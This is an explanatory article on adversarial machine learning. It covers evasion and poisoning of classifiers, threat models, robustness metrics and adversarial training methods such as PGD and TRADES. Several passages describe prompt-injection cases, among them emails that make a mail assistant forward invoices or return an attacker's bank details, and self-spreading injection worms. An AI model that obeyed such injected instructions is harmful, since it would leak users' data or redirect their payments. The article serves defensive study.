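# Adversarial training and other defences for machine-learning features in deployed software

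## Attacks on machine-learning features and how defences are measured

Many software products contain machine-learning features, whose output comes from a trained model instead of rules that a programmer wrote. Attackers design inputs to make these features fail, and adversarial machine learning is the study of such attacks and the defences against them. The best-known defence is adversarial training, in which developers attack their own model during training and teach it the correct response to each attack. Other defences operate outside the model, for example by filtering its inputs and outputs or by limiting what the feature may do.

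Three features illustrate most of what can go wrong. A malware classifier examines files and decides which to block, and a spam filter does the same for email. An assistant built on a language model reads and summarises a user's mail, and can send replies or fetch documents when the user asks.

### What the models compute

A classifier first turns its input into a list of numbers, which practitioners also call features (input features, to keep them apart from features of a product). For a PDF file, one input feature might be the number of times a certain keyword occurs. The classifier then turns the list into a score and compares the score with a threshold. The simplest score is linear:

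*s* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*

Each *x* is an input feature, each *w* is a weight set in training, and *b* is a constant. A neural network stacks many layers of these sums, with a nonlinear step between them, and also outputs a score.

Training requires labelled examples and a loss, a number that grows as the model's answers get worse. The training program repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. It chooses each adjustment using the gradient, which measures how fast the loss changes when each weight changes a little. An attacker can instead hold the weights fixed and compute the gradient of the score with respect to the input, which shows which changes to the file or picture would move the score fastest. For a linear score, that gradient is just the list of weights.

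A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes the text so far and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. This process produces both an assistant's replies and its commands to tools. For example, when the model writes a request in the agreed format to send an email, the surrounding program sends it.

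### The kinds of attack

In an evasion attack, the attacker alters the input while the feature is in use and leaves the training data alone. For example, a malware author may pad a malicious file with harmless content until the classifier lets it through. The padded file is an adversarial example, an input altered on purpose to make a model make a mistake.

Data poisoning happens during training. If a spam filter learns from what its users mark as spam, a spammer with enough accounts can mark spam as legitimate so that the filter lets more of it through after the next update. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, dates the first poisoning attacks on spam classification to 2008.

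An attacker may also want to steal the model or the data behind it. Model extraction means sending queries and using the answers to learn how the model works. Vassilev and colleagues mention researchers who trained a shadow copy of Proofpoint's email protection system, studied the copy, and used what they learned to evade the real system. Training-data extraction means getting a model to reveal data it was trained on. For example, a stranger might get an assistant trained on customer correspondence to reproduce a customer's address.

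Language models introduced two further attacks, and people often call both "prompt injection". In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker. For example, when the assistant refuses to write a phishing email, the user gets it by presenting the request as a scene in a novel. Vassilev (2025), in *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy*, a set of slides on the NIST scheme, classes this goal as misuse, which means deliberately circumventing restrictions imposed by a system's owner.

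In indirect prompt injection, the user is the victim. For example, an attacker sends the user an email containing an instruction to forward recent invoices to an outside address. When the user asks the assistant to summarise the inbox, the model reads the instruction and forwards the invoices. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the concept and demonstrated such attacks on Microsoft's Bing chat and on test applications built on GPT-4. It also pointed out that an assistant that can read and send mail could spread an injection from inbox to inbox like a computer worm.

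### Why small changes can flip a classifier

Suppose a malware classifier has 100 input features, each with a weight of +0.1 or −0.1, and blocks any file that scores above zero. A malicious file scores 0.3. The attacker changes every feature by 0.05, lowering those with positive weights and raising those with negative weights. Each change lowers the score by 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, so all 100 together lower it by 0.5. The file now scores −0.2 and passes, although no single feature has changed much. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically shift the score by about 0.05, so a tester who tried only random noise would think the classifier was stable.

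Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argue in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that many small changes to an input can add up to a large change in a linear model's score. If each input feature can change by at most ε, the average size of a weight is *m* and there are *n* features, an attacker can shift the score by up to ε*mn*. For a fixed ε, this shift grows with *n*, and even a small colour photograph can contain 100,000 numbers. They tested this on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% on ordinary images to 99% when each pixel could change by up to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, though people could still read the digits.

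Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a survey of twenty years of the field, trace adversarial attacks to studies from the mid-2000s in which small edits got spam past linear filters. They reject the common belief that the problem was first found in 2014. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a 2013 paper whose online copy is dated 2017, used gradients to attack detectors of malicious PDFs. Their attacker could add keywords to a file but not remove any, since removal tends to break the file. Five to ten additions were almost always enough to get past a linear detector. The attack raised the count of the keyword with the most favourable weight to a ceiling, then moved on to the next. A few large changes can therefore be as effective as many tiny ones, if the file format permits them.

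The term "adversarial example" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which showed that hardly perceptible changes to images could make neural networks misclassify them. In one test, deliberate changes caused every digit to be misclassified, although they were roughly a sixteenth as large as random noise that made digits barely readable but still left about half correctly classified. Many of the altered images also caused errors in networks with a different design or different training data, so an attacker can prepare an attack on one model and use it on another.

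Researchers still dispute how far the linear account explains the failures of deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested its central assumption, that a network behaves linearly between an input and its adversarial version, and found instead that the output was less linear along the attack direction than along random ones. Theoretical work on the question continues, for example in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026). The dispute matters less to someone building a defence, because the fast attack that Goodfellow and colleagues derived from the linear account works on deep networks whether or not the account is right.

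### Why a language model confuses instructions with data

An indirect prompt injection exploits the way an application passes text to a language model, so it requires no careful calculation. *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens* (2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which the program joins the trusted instruction ("summarise this message") and the outside data (the message) into one text, with markers between the parts. The model receives this text as a single stream of tokens and predicts what comes next.

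*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, contrasts prompt injection with an older attack. In SQL injection, text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the typed text to the database separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. A language model has no separate channel for data. If a job applicant hides an instruction in a CV to approve the candidate, a recruitment tool may follow the instruction. David C thinks the flaw may never have a complete fix and calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a program that someone with fewer privileges can trick into using its own.

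The confusion starts at the model's first step, which replaces each token with a list of numbers called an embedding. In a standard model, the word "forward" gets the same embedding in the user's request as in a stranger's email. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, applied a fixed rotation to the embeddings of all data tokens, so that a word has a different embedding in data than in instructions. They trained the models on ordinary tasks that included no attacks. Compared with models that already had markers and a prompt saying which part was data, the average share of successful attacks fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark of injections in text and from 45.6% to 28.1% on another, with little change in how well the models did ordinary work. The shared embedding therefore accounts for some of the successful attacks, but far from all of them.

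Most deployed systems rely on markers such as delimiters, role labels and written warnings. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls these useful but says they "do not create a hard security boundary". In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) propose that this is because models identify who is speaking by how the text sounds. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different role tags, such as user or tool output, and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to recognise the tag from the model's internal numbers. Since the passages were the same, the probe could learn only the effect of the tags. They then tagged text that sounded like a user as tool output. Consistent with their explanation, the probe gave an 88% probability in one model that the text came from the user and 9% that it came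 from a tool. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate also rose with role confusion, from 2% where the probe found the least to 70% where it found the most.

Even perfect separation of instructions from data would not stop every attack. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) notes that hostile data can do harm even when the model follows no outside instructions, for example through the values it passes to a tool. An assistant that copies a false account number from an invoice into a payment helps the attacker, even if the invoice contains no instructions.

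### Threat models

Calling a machine-learning feature "resistant to attack" means little without specifying the attack. A threat model defines the attacker's goals, knowledge and resources, and what the attacker can change.

The attacker's goal should be defined more precisely than "causes an error". Biggio and colleagues observe that a sensible malware author will try to make a file score well below the detection threshold, because the defender could catch a file that scores just under the threshold by lowering it slightly.

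An attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box access, which includes the model's weights and gradients, to black-box access, which includes only its outputs. White-box tests measure the worst case, but keeping the weights secret gives only limited protection. In a test by Biggio and colleagues, an attacker trained a substitute model on 100 files labelled with the target's outputs. Attacks developed on the substitute succeeded only slightly less often than attacks made with full knowledge of the target. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

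What the attacker can change depends on the product. For images, researchers usually cap the change to each pixel. A spammer can alter only so many words before the message no longer works as an advertisement. Someone attacking a mail assistant can write an entire email but cannot edit the user's request or the developer's instructions. *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens* assumes an attacker in the same position, who knows the instruction and the prompt format but controls only the data.

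An attack requires queries, computing power and the attacker's own time. A static attack, which its author wrote in advance and does not change to suit the defence under test, uses very little of these. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and changes the attack to defeat it. Many defences that looked strong against static attacks have failed against adaptive ones.

### The measures

| Measure | Definition |
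|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | Share of test inputs that a classifier gets right when nobody attacks it |
| Robust accuracy | Share of test inputs that it still gets right when a tester attacks each one within a stated limit |
| Benign utility | How well a language-model feature does its job when nobody attacks it, such as the share of user tasks it completes |
| Attack success rate (ASR) | Share of attacked cases in which the attacker reaches the goal |
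| ASR@k | The same share when the attacker gets *k* attempts at each case |
| False-positive rate | Share of harmless inputs that a detector (a separate model that flags suspect inputs or outputs) flags |

The model that distinguished 3s from 7s had a clean accuracy of 98.4% and a robust accuracy of 1% when each pixel could change by up to 0.25. Robust accuracy is meaningful only for a stated limit, and it also depends on the attack. For a linear model, the tester can calculate the most damaging change exactly. For a neural network, the tester has only the best attack found so far, and a better one may lower the figure. In Biggio and colleagues' tests of PDF detectors, the neural networks at first looked much more robust than the linear models because the gradient was nearly flat and the attack stalled. The attack progressed again once the researchers added a term that made the altered files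 more like legitimate ones.

An attack success rate (ASR) depends on what counts as success and how many tries the attacker gets. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tested a mail-reading agent on five malicious tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to a stranger to stealing the user's files and demanding a ransom. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* gives an average success rate of 57% on a single attempt and 80% over 25 attempts (ASR@25). The model dates from October 2024, so the rates are out of date, but the gap between them is still informative. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of 25 would almost always have succeeded. The average hid large differences between tasks, some of which resisted repeated attempts.

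Repetition matters most when the ASR is low. If attempts are independent, an ASR of 1% becomes an ASR@25 of about 22%, and sending 25 emails is easy. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models. Participants succeeded at least once against every model, though success rates differed sharply between models.

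The attack figures are meaningful only alongside a measure of performance in ordinary use, because a filter that blocks all mail has an ASR of zero, and so does an assistant that refuses every request. Tekeste and colleagues therefore advise researchers to report clean and robust accuracy together and to give attackers equal budgets when comparing defences. Biggio and colleagues fixed the false-positive rate of their detectors at 0.5% before counting how many attacks got through. Even at that rate, a spam filter handling a million legitimate messages a day would block 5,000 of them.

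## Choosing which attacks to defend against

No team can defend a feature against every known attack, and for most features, some attacks have no plausible attacker. A team can narrow the choice by asking who gains if the feature fails, what those people can change, what feedback they get, how much a successful attack would harm the user, and whether the surrounding software offers an easier way in.

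### Five questions about the product

The *AI Exchange* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, contrasts a spam filter with a skin-diagnosis app. A spammer profits when the filter misses spam, and can reword the message to make that happen. A patient who photographs a rash for the app doesn't want a wrong answer and has little control over the picture. That can change with the setting, since a patient seeking compensation from a restaurant might want to fake a skin disease. The team should therefore list the people involved and their motives before it considers attack techniques.

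The form of an attack depends on what the attacker can change. A malware author can rewrite any part of a file as long as it still runs. A card thief can choose the amount and time of a purchase but cannot edit the cardholder's past purchases, which a fraud detector also uses.

An attacker who sees a score after every attempt can quickly improve an attack step by step, but without feedback has to guess. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) describes how Facebook's spam detection withholds feedback. The system has several layers, each mixing machine learning with other techniques, and the early layers block bulk attempts. The verdict combines several layers and arrives after a delay, so a spammer cannot easily tell which change helped.

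A successful attack can cost far more than an ordinary mistake. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, give the example of a loan that a model approves in error. An honest borrower may return the money or be compelled to by a court, but a fraudster will already have moved it to a country that does not cooperate in recovering it.

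Attackers also weigh attacking the model against attacking other parts of the system. Raff and colleagues point out that anyone able to alter a hospital's scans undetected could more easily alter the patient's record. The better fix is sometimes outside the model too. Two people in China fooled a tax office's facial recognition and collected $77 million through false invoices. Raff and colleagues suggest having users register in person and receive a cryptographic key, which would make the face check much less important. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues note in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* that researchers tend to study models in isolation from the systems that contain them. Researchers therefore often miss such options.

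### Which defences answer which attacks

*ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems published by the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, also lists defences, as does OWASP's guide. The table summarises their advice. Model theft here includes model extraction and stealing the stored weights.

| Attack | Does adversarial training address it? | Other defences |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Yes, using altered inputs with correct labels | Detectors, query limits, less detailed outputs |
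| Indirect prompt injection | Yes, using injected instructions that the model learns to ignore | Filters, limits on actions, human approval |
| Jailbreak | Yes, using jailbreak prompts paired with safe replies | Filters on prompts and replies |
| Data poisoning | No | Vetted training data, checks on labels, a clean earlier version to restore |
| Model theft | No | Logins, query limits, monitoring, restricted access to the weights |
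| Training-data extraction | No | Keeping sensitive data out of training, filtering outputs, differential privacy (adding randomness that hides any one person's record) |

A vendor's claim of adversarial training is not evidence of protection against poisoning, because the method treats the labels in the training data as correct. Suppose a spammer slips a message labelled "legitimate" into that data. The training program will look for variants of the message that the filter blocks, and train the filter to let them through. The false label then does more damage than it would without adversarial training. OWASP includes adversarial training among its controls for poisoning, but a developer who has trained only on altered inputs would need to test with poisoned data to have evidence of protection.

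The claim is also uninformative about model theft. An attacker can copy a model without making it give wrong answers, and a hardened model answers ordinary inputs much as any other model does. Query limits make copying slower and more expensive, but MITRE warns that they may fail against attacks that require few requests. Biggio and colleagues built a substitute model using only 100 labelled files.

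Training a model against one attack in the table also does not automatically protect it against another. A model that refuses to write a phishing email may still obey an instruction hidden in a phishing email it reads. A buyer should therefore ask which attacks the vendor generated during training.

### What real attackers do

Much research on evasion assumes that attackers compute gradients. Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident that involved gradients or adversarial examples of the kind researchers study. They then obtained data from a security company whose phishing detector uses deep learning. In July 2022, the detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 pages, so human experts had to sort them. Most were unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the rest, the researchers found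 decades-old evasion tricks.

These data cannot rule out more sophisticated attackers. A page confidently classified as harmless would not appear among the uncertain ones, so the sample may be missing the best attacks. Apruzzese and colleagues concede that they cannot yet prove the claim in their title.

Later sources have not overturned this finding. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on detectors of intrusions in network traffic, repeats it and adds a reason. Outsiders can neither see such a detector's gradients nor query it, so the practical attack is to change the input blindly. MITRE grades attack techniques by the evidence for their use. Its July 2026 edition gives the grade "realized", meaning that attackers have used the technique in real incidents, to manual modification of inputs, model extraction and direct prompt injection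 (in which the attacker is the user). It gives the lower grade "demonstrated" to gradient attacks with full access to the model, query-based attacks, attacks transferred from a substitute model and indirect prompt injection.

Manual modification can earn an attacker a lot of money. According to MITRE, a man filed at least 180 false unemployment claims in California under stolen identities between October 2020 and December 2021. He made fake driving licences with photographs of himself in wigs, then wore the matching wig in the selfie that the identity-checking company ID.me compared with each licence. He received at least $3.4 million and was later sentenced to six years and nine months in prison.

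Researchers usually measure the difficulty of an attack by counting queries, which leaves out human effort. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a black-box detector, the winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team used 608. Both teams relied only on their own expertise, and the third-placed team submitted first, so its attack may have taken less time despite using more queries. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on adversarial machine learning from four leading security conferences. Only three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted human effort.

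This evidence is a reason for defenders to include crude attacks alongside optimised ones in their training and test data. A defence that stops only poorly informed attackers also has some value, since Apruzzese and colleagues consider such attackers more common.

### What firms do

Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers who had worked on predictive models in companies. Nearly half did not know of adversarial machine learning. Only one had implemented a defence, only one had checked a model for adversarial weaknesses before release, and none monitored their models for attacks.

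Ignorance was part of the explanation, but participants also misjudged their exposure and worked in organisations that made nobody responsible for the problem. One worked for a firm that offered its models through a public interface, yet believed an attacker would need to break into the firm's internal systems to create adversarial examples. Another expected the security team to stop any attack, but had never worked on a project with them. Several mentioned deadlines and budgets, and one who built financial models said the bank would not accept lower accuracy.

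Mink and colleagues recruited through the freelancing site Upwork and sought a varied rather than representative sample. The participants were mostly young men, and the interviews predate the spread of assistants that can act on a user's accounts. The proportions are therefore weak evidence about firms in general, though other interviews had similar findings. Siva Kumar and colleagues (2020) spoke to 28 companies, and Raff and colleagues report that only six of these were ready to assign staff to building robust models. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) cites interviews by Boenisch and colleagues with 72 participants, who showed little awareness of the threats because functionality took priority.

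### When hardening is worth the cost

Firms that do nothing may still be making a reasonable choice. Raff and colleagues argue that most have no immediate need for a robust model, and they support this with a simple calculation. Let *A* be the accuracy of the ordinary model, *p* the share of inputs that are attacks, and *z* the accuracy lost through hardening. An ordinary error costs *c*ₙ and a successful attack costs *c*ₐ. If every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, its expected cost per input is

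*c*ₙ(1 − *p*)(1 − *A*) + *c*ₐ*p*

The hardened model makes more ordinary errors, but the calculation assumes that it gets attacked inputs wrong no more often than others:

*c*ₙ(1 − *p*)(1 − *A* + *z*) + *c*ₐ*p*(1 − *A* + *z*)

When both kinds of error are equally harmful, the two expressions are equal at *z* = *Ap*. For a model with 95% accuracy and attacks making up 1% of inputs, *z* is 0.95 percentage points. Hardening is then worthwhile only if accuracy stays above 94.05%, even before counting the extra cost of training.

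The result depends heavily on the assumption that a successful attack and an ordinary error do equal harm. If the attack is ten times as harmful, the same equations give a break-even accuracy of about 86.3%, so a hardened model can lose far more accuracy and still be worth using. The calculation also treats attacked inputs as no harder than ordinary ones, which makes hardening look better than it is, because hardened models usually do worse under attack. A team should use its own figures, and can estimate *p* by having people check a random sample of the model's decisions, which Raff and colleagues recommend to everyone.

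Their other advice is mostly ordinary security and product design, such as requiring a verified account before anyone can use the model, or retraining every quarter so that old attacks stop working. At the facial-recognition company Clearview AI, a misconfigured code repository let an outsider register an account and find working credentials for the company's storage. MITRE concludes from this that protection for machine learning should come on top of basics such as multi-factor authentication and minimal access rights.

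Raff and colleagues make exceptions for governments and their suppliers, for banks and other lucrative targets, and for companies whose models are used in other firms' products. They also recommend hardening models when attackers can reverse-engineer the product on their own machines, as they can with antivirus software. For everyone else, they expect the need for hardening to grow, because attackers will target the model once ordinary security has blocked easier attacks.

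Assistants that can act on a user's accounts are the main challenge to this position. An attacker needs only an email to try to hijack one, without using gradients, and a successful attack may expose a whole mailbox or a bank payment. OWASP warns that such agents have a wide attack surface, and advises developers not to let the model decide who may access what. The eight case studies by Raff and colleagues offer little guidance on these assistants, because none involves an agent and Raff and colleagues left out attacks that relied on human effort alone. Such attacks include hand-written injections and the 2016 campaign in which users of the forum 4chan taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post abuse.

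Still, the case for urgency rests more on demonstrations than on recorded losses. Zenity Labs' *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You* describes an attempt to observe real attackers using a network of decoy agents. Zenity sells security for AI agents, so it has a commercial interest in the findings. Both camps would begin by limiting what the agent may do. They disagree about whether to harden the model too, which depends on how much harm an attacker can do within those limits.

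### A threat model for the mail assistant

The people who gain from attacking the mail assistant are thieves who want the contents of a mailbox and fraudsters who want to redirect a payment. They can write entire emails, including text that the user never sees. A victim's assistant may give them little feedback, but they can open their own account with the same product and practise there.

Two exercises in MITRE's catalogue show the harm a successful attack could do. In March 2024, researchers built a test assistant that stored incoming mail and consulted it when drafting replies. One malicious email made the assistant put private data into later replies, together with a copy of the malicious instructions, which could then infect the recipient's assistant. In August 2024, Zenity sent an email to a user of Microsoft 365 Copilot. When the user asked for a supplier's bank details, Copilot returned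 the attacker's account number and presented it as coming from a trustworthy document. Forbidding Copilot to send mail or make payments would not have prevented the fraud, because the user would have made the transfer personally. That is a good reason to harden the model as well as limit its actions.

Some attacks are easier than injection. A fraudster can email the user claiming that a supplier has changed banks, and a thief can steal the user's password. The team needs ordinary defences against both, but injection still matters because it can work on a careful user who would never have believed the email.

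The other attacks matter less to this team. Users who jailbreak the assistant gain no access to anyone else's mail. If an outside supplier trains and runs the model, protecting its training data and weights is mainly the supplier's job, and the team should cover it in the contract. But every stranger who writes to the user adds to the store of past emails, so the team should treat everything in it as a possible injection.

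The resulting threat model is five lines long. The limit of 25 emails is a judgement, and the third line would have to change if the model's weights were public.

1. The attacker is an outsider who wants the assistant to send private data to an outside address or to give the user false payment details.
2. The attacker controls the full content of up to 25 emails and their attachments, but not the user's requests, the developer's instructions or the model's weights.
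3. The attacker knows how the defences work and can practise without limit on a separate account, with black-box access.
4. The attack succeeds if any of the 25 emails achieves either goal, even when the user completes the final step.
5. Other controls cover stolen passwords, emails that deceive the user directly, jailbreaks, and poisoning or theft of the supplier's model.

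## Training a classifier on adversarial examples

Once a team has stated what an attacker can change, it can write that limit into the training program. Classifiers are the simplest case. Researchers developed the method mainly on images, which are already lists of numbers and look much the same to a person after a small change to every pixel. Most of the results below come from CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats and trucks. A malware or spam classifier needs a different limit on the attacker but uses the same training loop.

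### The objective

Ordinary training looks for weights that give a low average loss on the training examples. Adversarial training looks for weights that still give a low average loss after an attacker has altered every example to make the loss as large as possible. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, expressed this as a single objective, which most later work has adopted:

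min over *θ* of E [ max over *δ* in *S* of *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*) ]

- *x* is an input, such as a photograph, and *y* is its correct label.
- *δ* is the change that the attacker adds to the input, with one number for each pixel value.
- *S* is the set of changes that the threat model permits.
- *θ* stands for the model's weights, and *L* is the loss.
- E is the average over all the examples the classifier may meet. In practice, the training examples stand in for these.

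For images, *S* usually contains every change that alters each pixel value by at most ε. Researchers call this an ℓ∞ limit (pronounced "L-infinity").

The developer solves the outer minimisation by choosing the weights, and the attacker solves the inner maximisation by choosing *δ*. The attacker chooses after the weights are fixed and with full knowledge of them, so the objective assumes white-box access. If a developer could bring the objective's value close to zero, almost no permitted change to any input would fool the classifier. However, *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) points out that finding the exact inner maximum for a neural network is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an efficient way to do it. Developers therefore train against the best attack that is practical to run, and a low loss against that attack doesn't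 guarantee that other permitted changes will fail.

### Projected gradient descent

The usual attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which raises the loss in small steps and trims any change that goes over the limit. For each training picture, the program does the following:

1. It starts from a random change within the limit.
2. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel value.
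3. It moves each pixel value by a fixed step α in whichever direction raises the loss. Only the sign of the gradient matters here, not its size.
4. It cuts back any total change larger than ε, and keeps every pixel value within the valid range.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until it has taken *K* attack steps.
6. It adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered picture, using the original, correct label.

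Steps 3 and 4 together make up one PGD update:

*δ* ← clip(*δ* + α · sign(gradient), −ε, +ε)

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues limited the change to each pixel value to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255 (written 8/255) and used seven attack steps of 2. Suppose three pixel values are 100, 150 and 200, and the random start changes them by +1, +3 and −2. In the first three steps, the gradient is positive for the first and third values and negative for the second, so the changes become +7, −3 and +4. At the fourth step, the gradient is 0.9, −0.2 and −0.05. The program adds 2 to the first change and subtracts 2 from the others, which gives +9, −5 and +2. The first change is over the limit, so the program cuts it to +8. The pixel values are now 108, 145 and 202.

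The third value reversed direction because the gradient changes as the picture changes. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the one-step attack that Goodfellow and colleagues derived from their linear account, cannot correct its direction this way. It computes the gradient once, at the original picture, and moves every pixel value by the full 8.

PGD could still miss the most damaging change. To see how likely this was, Mądry and colleagues ran it on individual pictures from 100,000 random starting points. The final losses were tightly clustered, with no outliers, so they conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. The conjecture has held up fairly well. Their CIFAR-10 network had a robust accuracy of 45.8% against a 20-step attack. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests published models with a standard set of four attacks called AutoAttack, lists 44.0% for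 a network trained by their method.

The same network's robust accuracy was 50.0% against a seven-step attack and 56.1% against FGSM. Its clean accuracy was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for a network of the same design after ordinary training.

### The limit, the steps and the size of the network

The limit on how much an attacker can change each pixel should come from the threat model, because adversarial training may give little protection beyond it. Mądry and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits with a limit of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. It classified 89.3% of digits correctly under their strongest attack within that limit, but accuracy fell sharply when the attacker could slightly exceed it. Choosing a very large limit does not solve this, because above 0.5 an attacker can turn every picture the same uniform grey, and no classifier can then recover the label.

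An attack with more steps finds more damaging changes to the input but takes longer. Ten steps is now common for CIFAR-10. Testing should use more steps than training did, and several random starts, because a network may resist only the attack it was trained on.

A classifier needs more capacity to resist attacks than to classify ordinary inputs, because it must give the same answer throughout the region around each example. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against projected gradient descent (PGD) attacks, some ended up predicting the same class for every picture, although they could learn the task well from unaltered examples. A developer whose training run fails this way should try a larger network before giving up on the method.

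### Single-step training and sudden collapse

Training with a one-step attack would take much less compute, and Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) showed in *Fast is better than free* that it can work. They trained CIFAR-10 classifiers to withstand changes of up to 8/255, then tested them with a 50-step PGD attack from ten random starts.

| Attack used in training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Training time |
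|---|---|---|---|
| One step of 8/255 from the original picture | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12 minutes |
| One step of 10/255 from a random start | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12 minutes |
| One step of 16/255 from a random start | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12 minutes |
| Seven steps | 82.5% | 50.7% | 69 minutes |

Training with a random start and a moderate step gave most of the robustness of seven-step training in less than a fifth of the time. With a larger step or no random start, the classifier had no robustness, although its clean accuracy was slightly higher. Wong and colleagues called this failure catastrophic overfitting.

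The collapse is sudden. Andriushchenko and Flammarion followed one network through single-step training and found that the collapse came around the 23rd epoch (an epoch is one pass through the training data). Accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under the single-step attack rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. A developer who tested only with the single-step attack would have mistaken the collapse for a large improvement.

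Andriushchenko and Flammarion traced the collapse to the shape of the loss. A one-step attack finds the worst permitted change only if the gradient is roughly constant across the permitted region. Training can defeat the one-step attack by making the loss strongly curved near each picture, so that the gradient there no longer points towards the damaging changes. Those changes still exist, and an attack with several steps finds them. To measure the curvature, they compared the direction of the gradient at each picture with its direction at a random point nearby. The two directions stopped agreeing when the collapse occurred.

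Wong and colleagues thought a random start helps by making the training attacks more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this and found that it mainly makes the average change smaller. With both runs stopped early, starting from the original picture with a step of 7/255 gave 45.4% robust accuracy, almost the same as the 45.6% from a random start with a larger step. In their experiments, a random start raised the largest workable limit only from 6/255 to 9/255, and at 10/255 robust accuracy was again zero. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) found that a random start delayed the collapse from about the 20th epoch to the 70th but didn't prevent it.

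Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed a remedy called GradAlign, which adds a penalty to the loss when the gradients at neighbouring points point in different directions. Single-step training with this penalty did not collapse at any perturbation limit they tried, and its results were close to those of ten-step training. A team with enough computing power can avoid collapse more simply by using several steps. A team that trains with one step should run a multi-step attack on held-out examples after every epoch and stop training when robust accuracy drops.

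### Overfitting late in training

Multi-step training can also fail, but more slowly. With ordinary training, developers usually let a large network train for as long as possible, since this rarely hurts its accuracy on new data. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that after a certain point in adversarial training, the loss on attacked training examples keeps falling but robust accuracy on new examples gets worse. They saw this problem, called robust overfitting, on four image datasets and with two kinds of limit on the attacker.

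The best remedy they found was early stopping, or keeping the model from before the decline. Other standard treatments for overfitting did not improve much on it when used alone. Early stopping also matched the gains of nearly all recent refinements to adversarial training. Researchers had apparently been comparing their new methods with a baseline that had trained for too long. The fair measure of a vendor's new training method is therefore how much it improves on plain PGD training with early stopping.

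Early stopping requires a separate set of examples, because a developer who picks the best version using the test set will overstate its robustness. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, by Wu, Song and colleagues, describes a widely used recipe in which the developer sets aside 1,024 training images, attacks them with 40-step PGD after every epoch, and keeps the version with the highest robust accuracy.

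### Balancing accuracy and robustness with TRADES

In the basic method, the model trains only on attacked examples, and the developer has no direct control over how much clean accuracy it loses. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) introduced TRADES, a loss that provides this control. The paper divides a classifier's errors under attack into two groups. Natural errors are inputs that the classifier gets wrong even without an attack. Boundary errors are inputs that it gets right but lie so close to the boundary between two classes that a permitted change can push them across. If a classifier has 94% clean accuracy and 74% robust accuracy, its natural error is 6% and its boundary error is 20%.

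TRADES has one term for each group:

*L*(*f*(*x*), *y*) + β · max over *δ* in *S* of KL(*f*(*x*), *f*(*x* + *δ*))

Here *f*(*x*) is the list of probabilities the model gives the classes. The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered input. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much two lists of probabilities differ, so the second term penalises the model when an attack changes its output. The program finds *δ* with PGD as before, but looks for the change that alters the probabilities most. The number β sets the weight of the second term. That term does not use the correct label, so developers can also apply it to unlabelled data.

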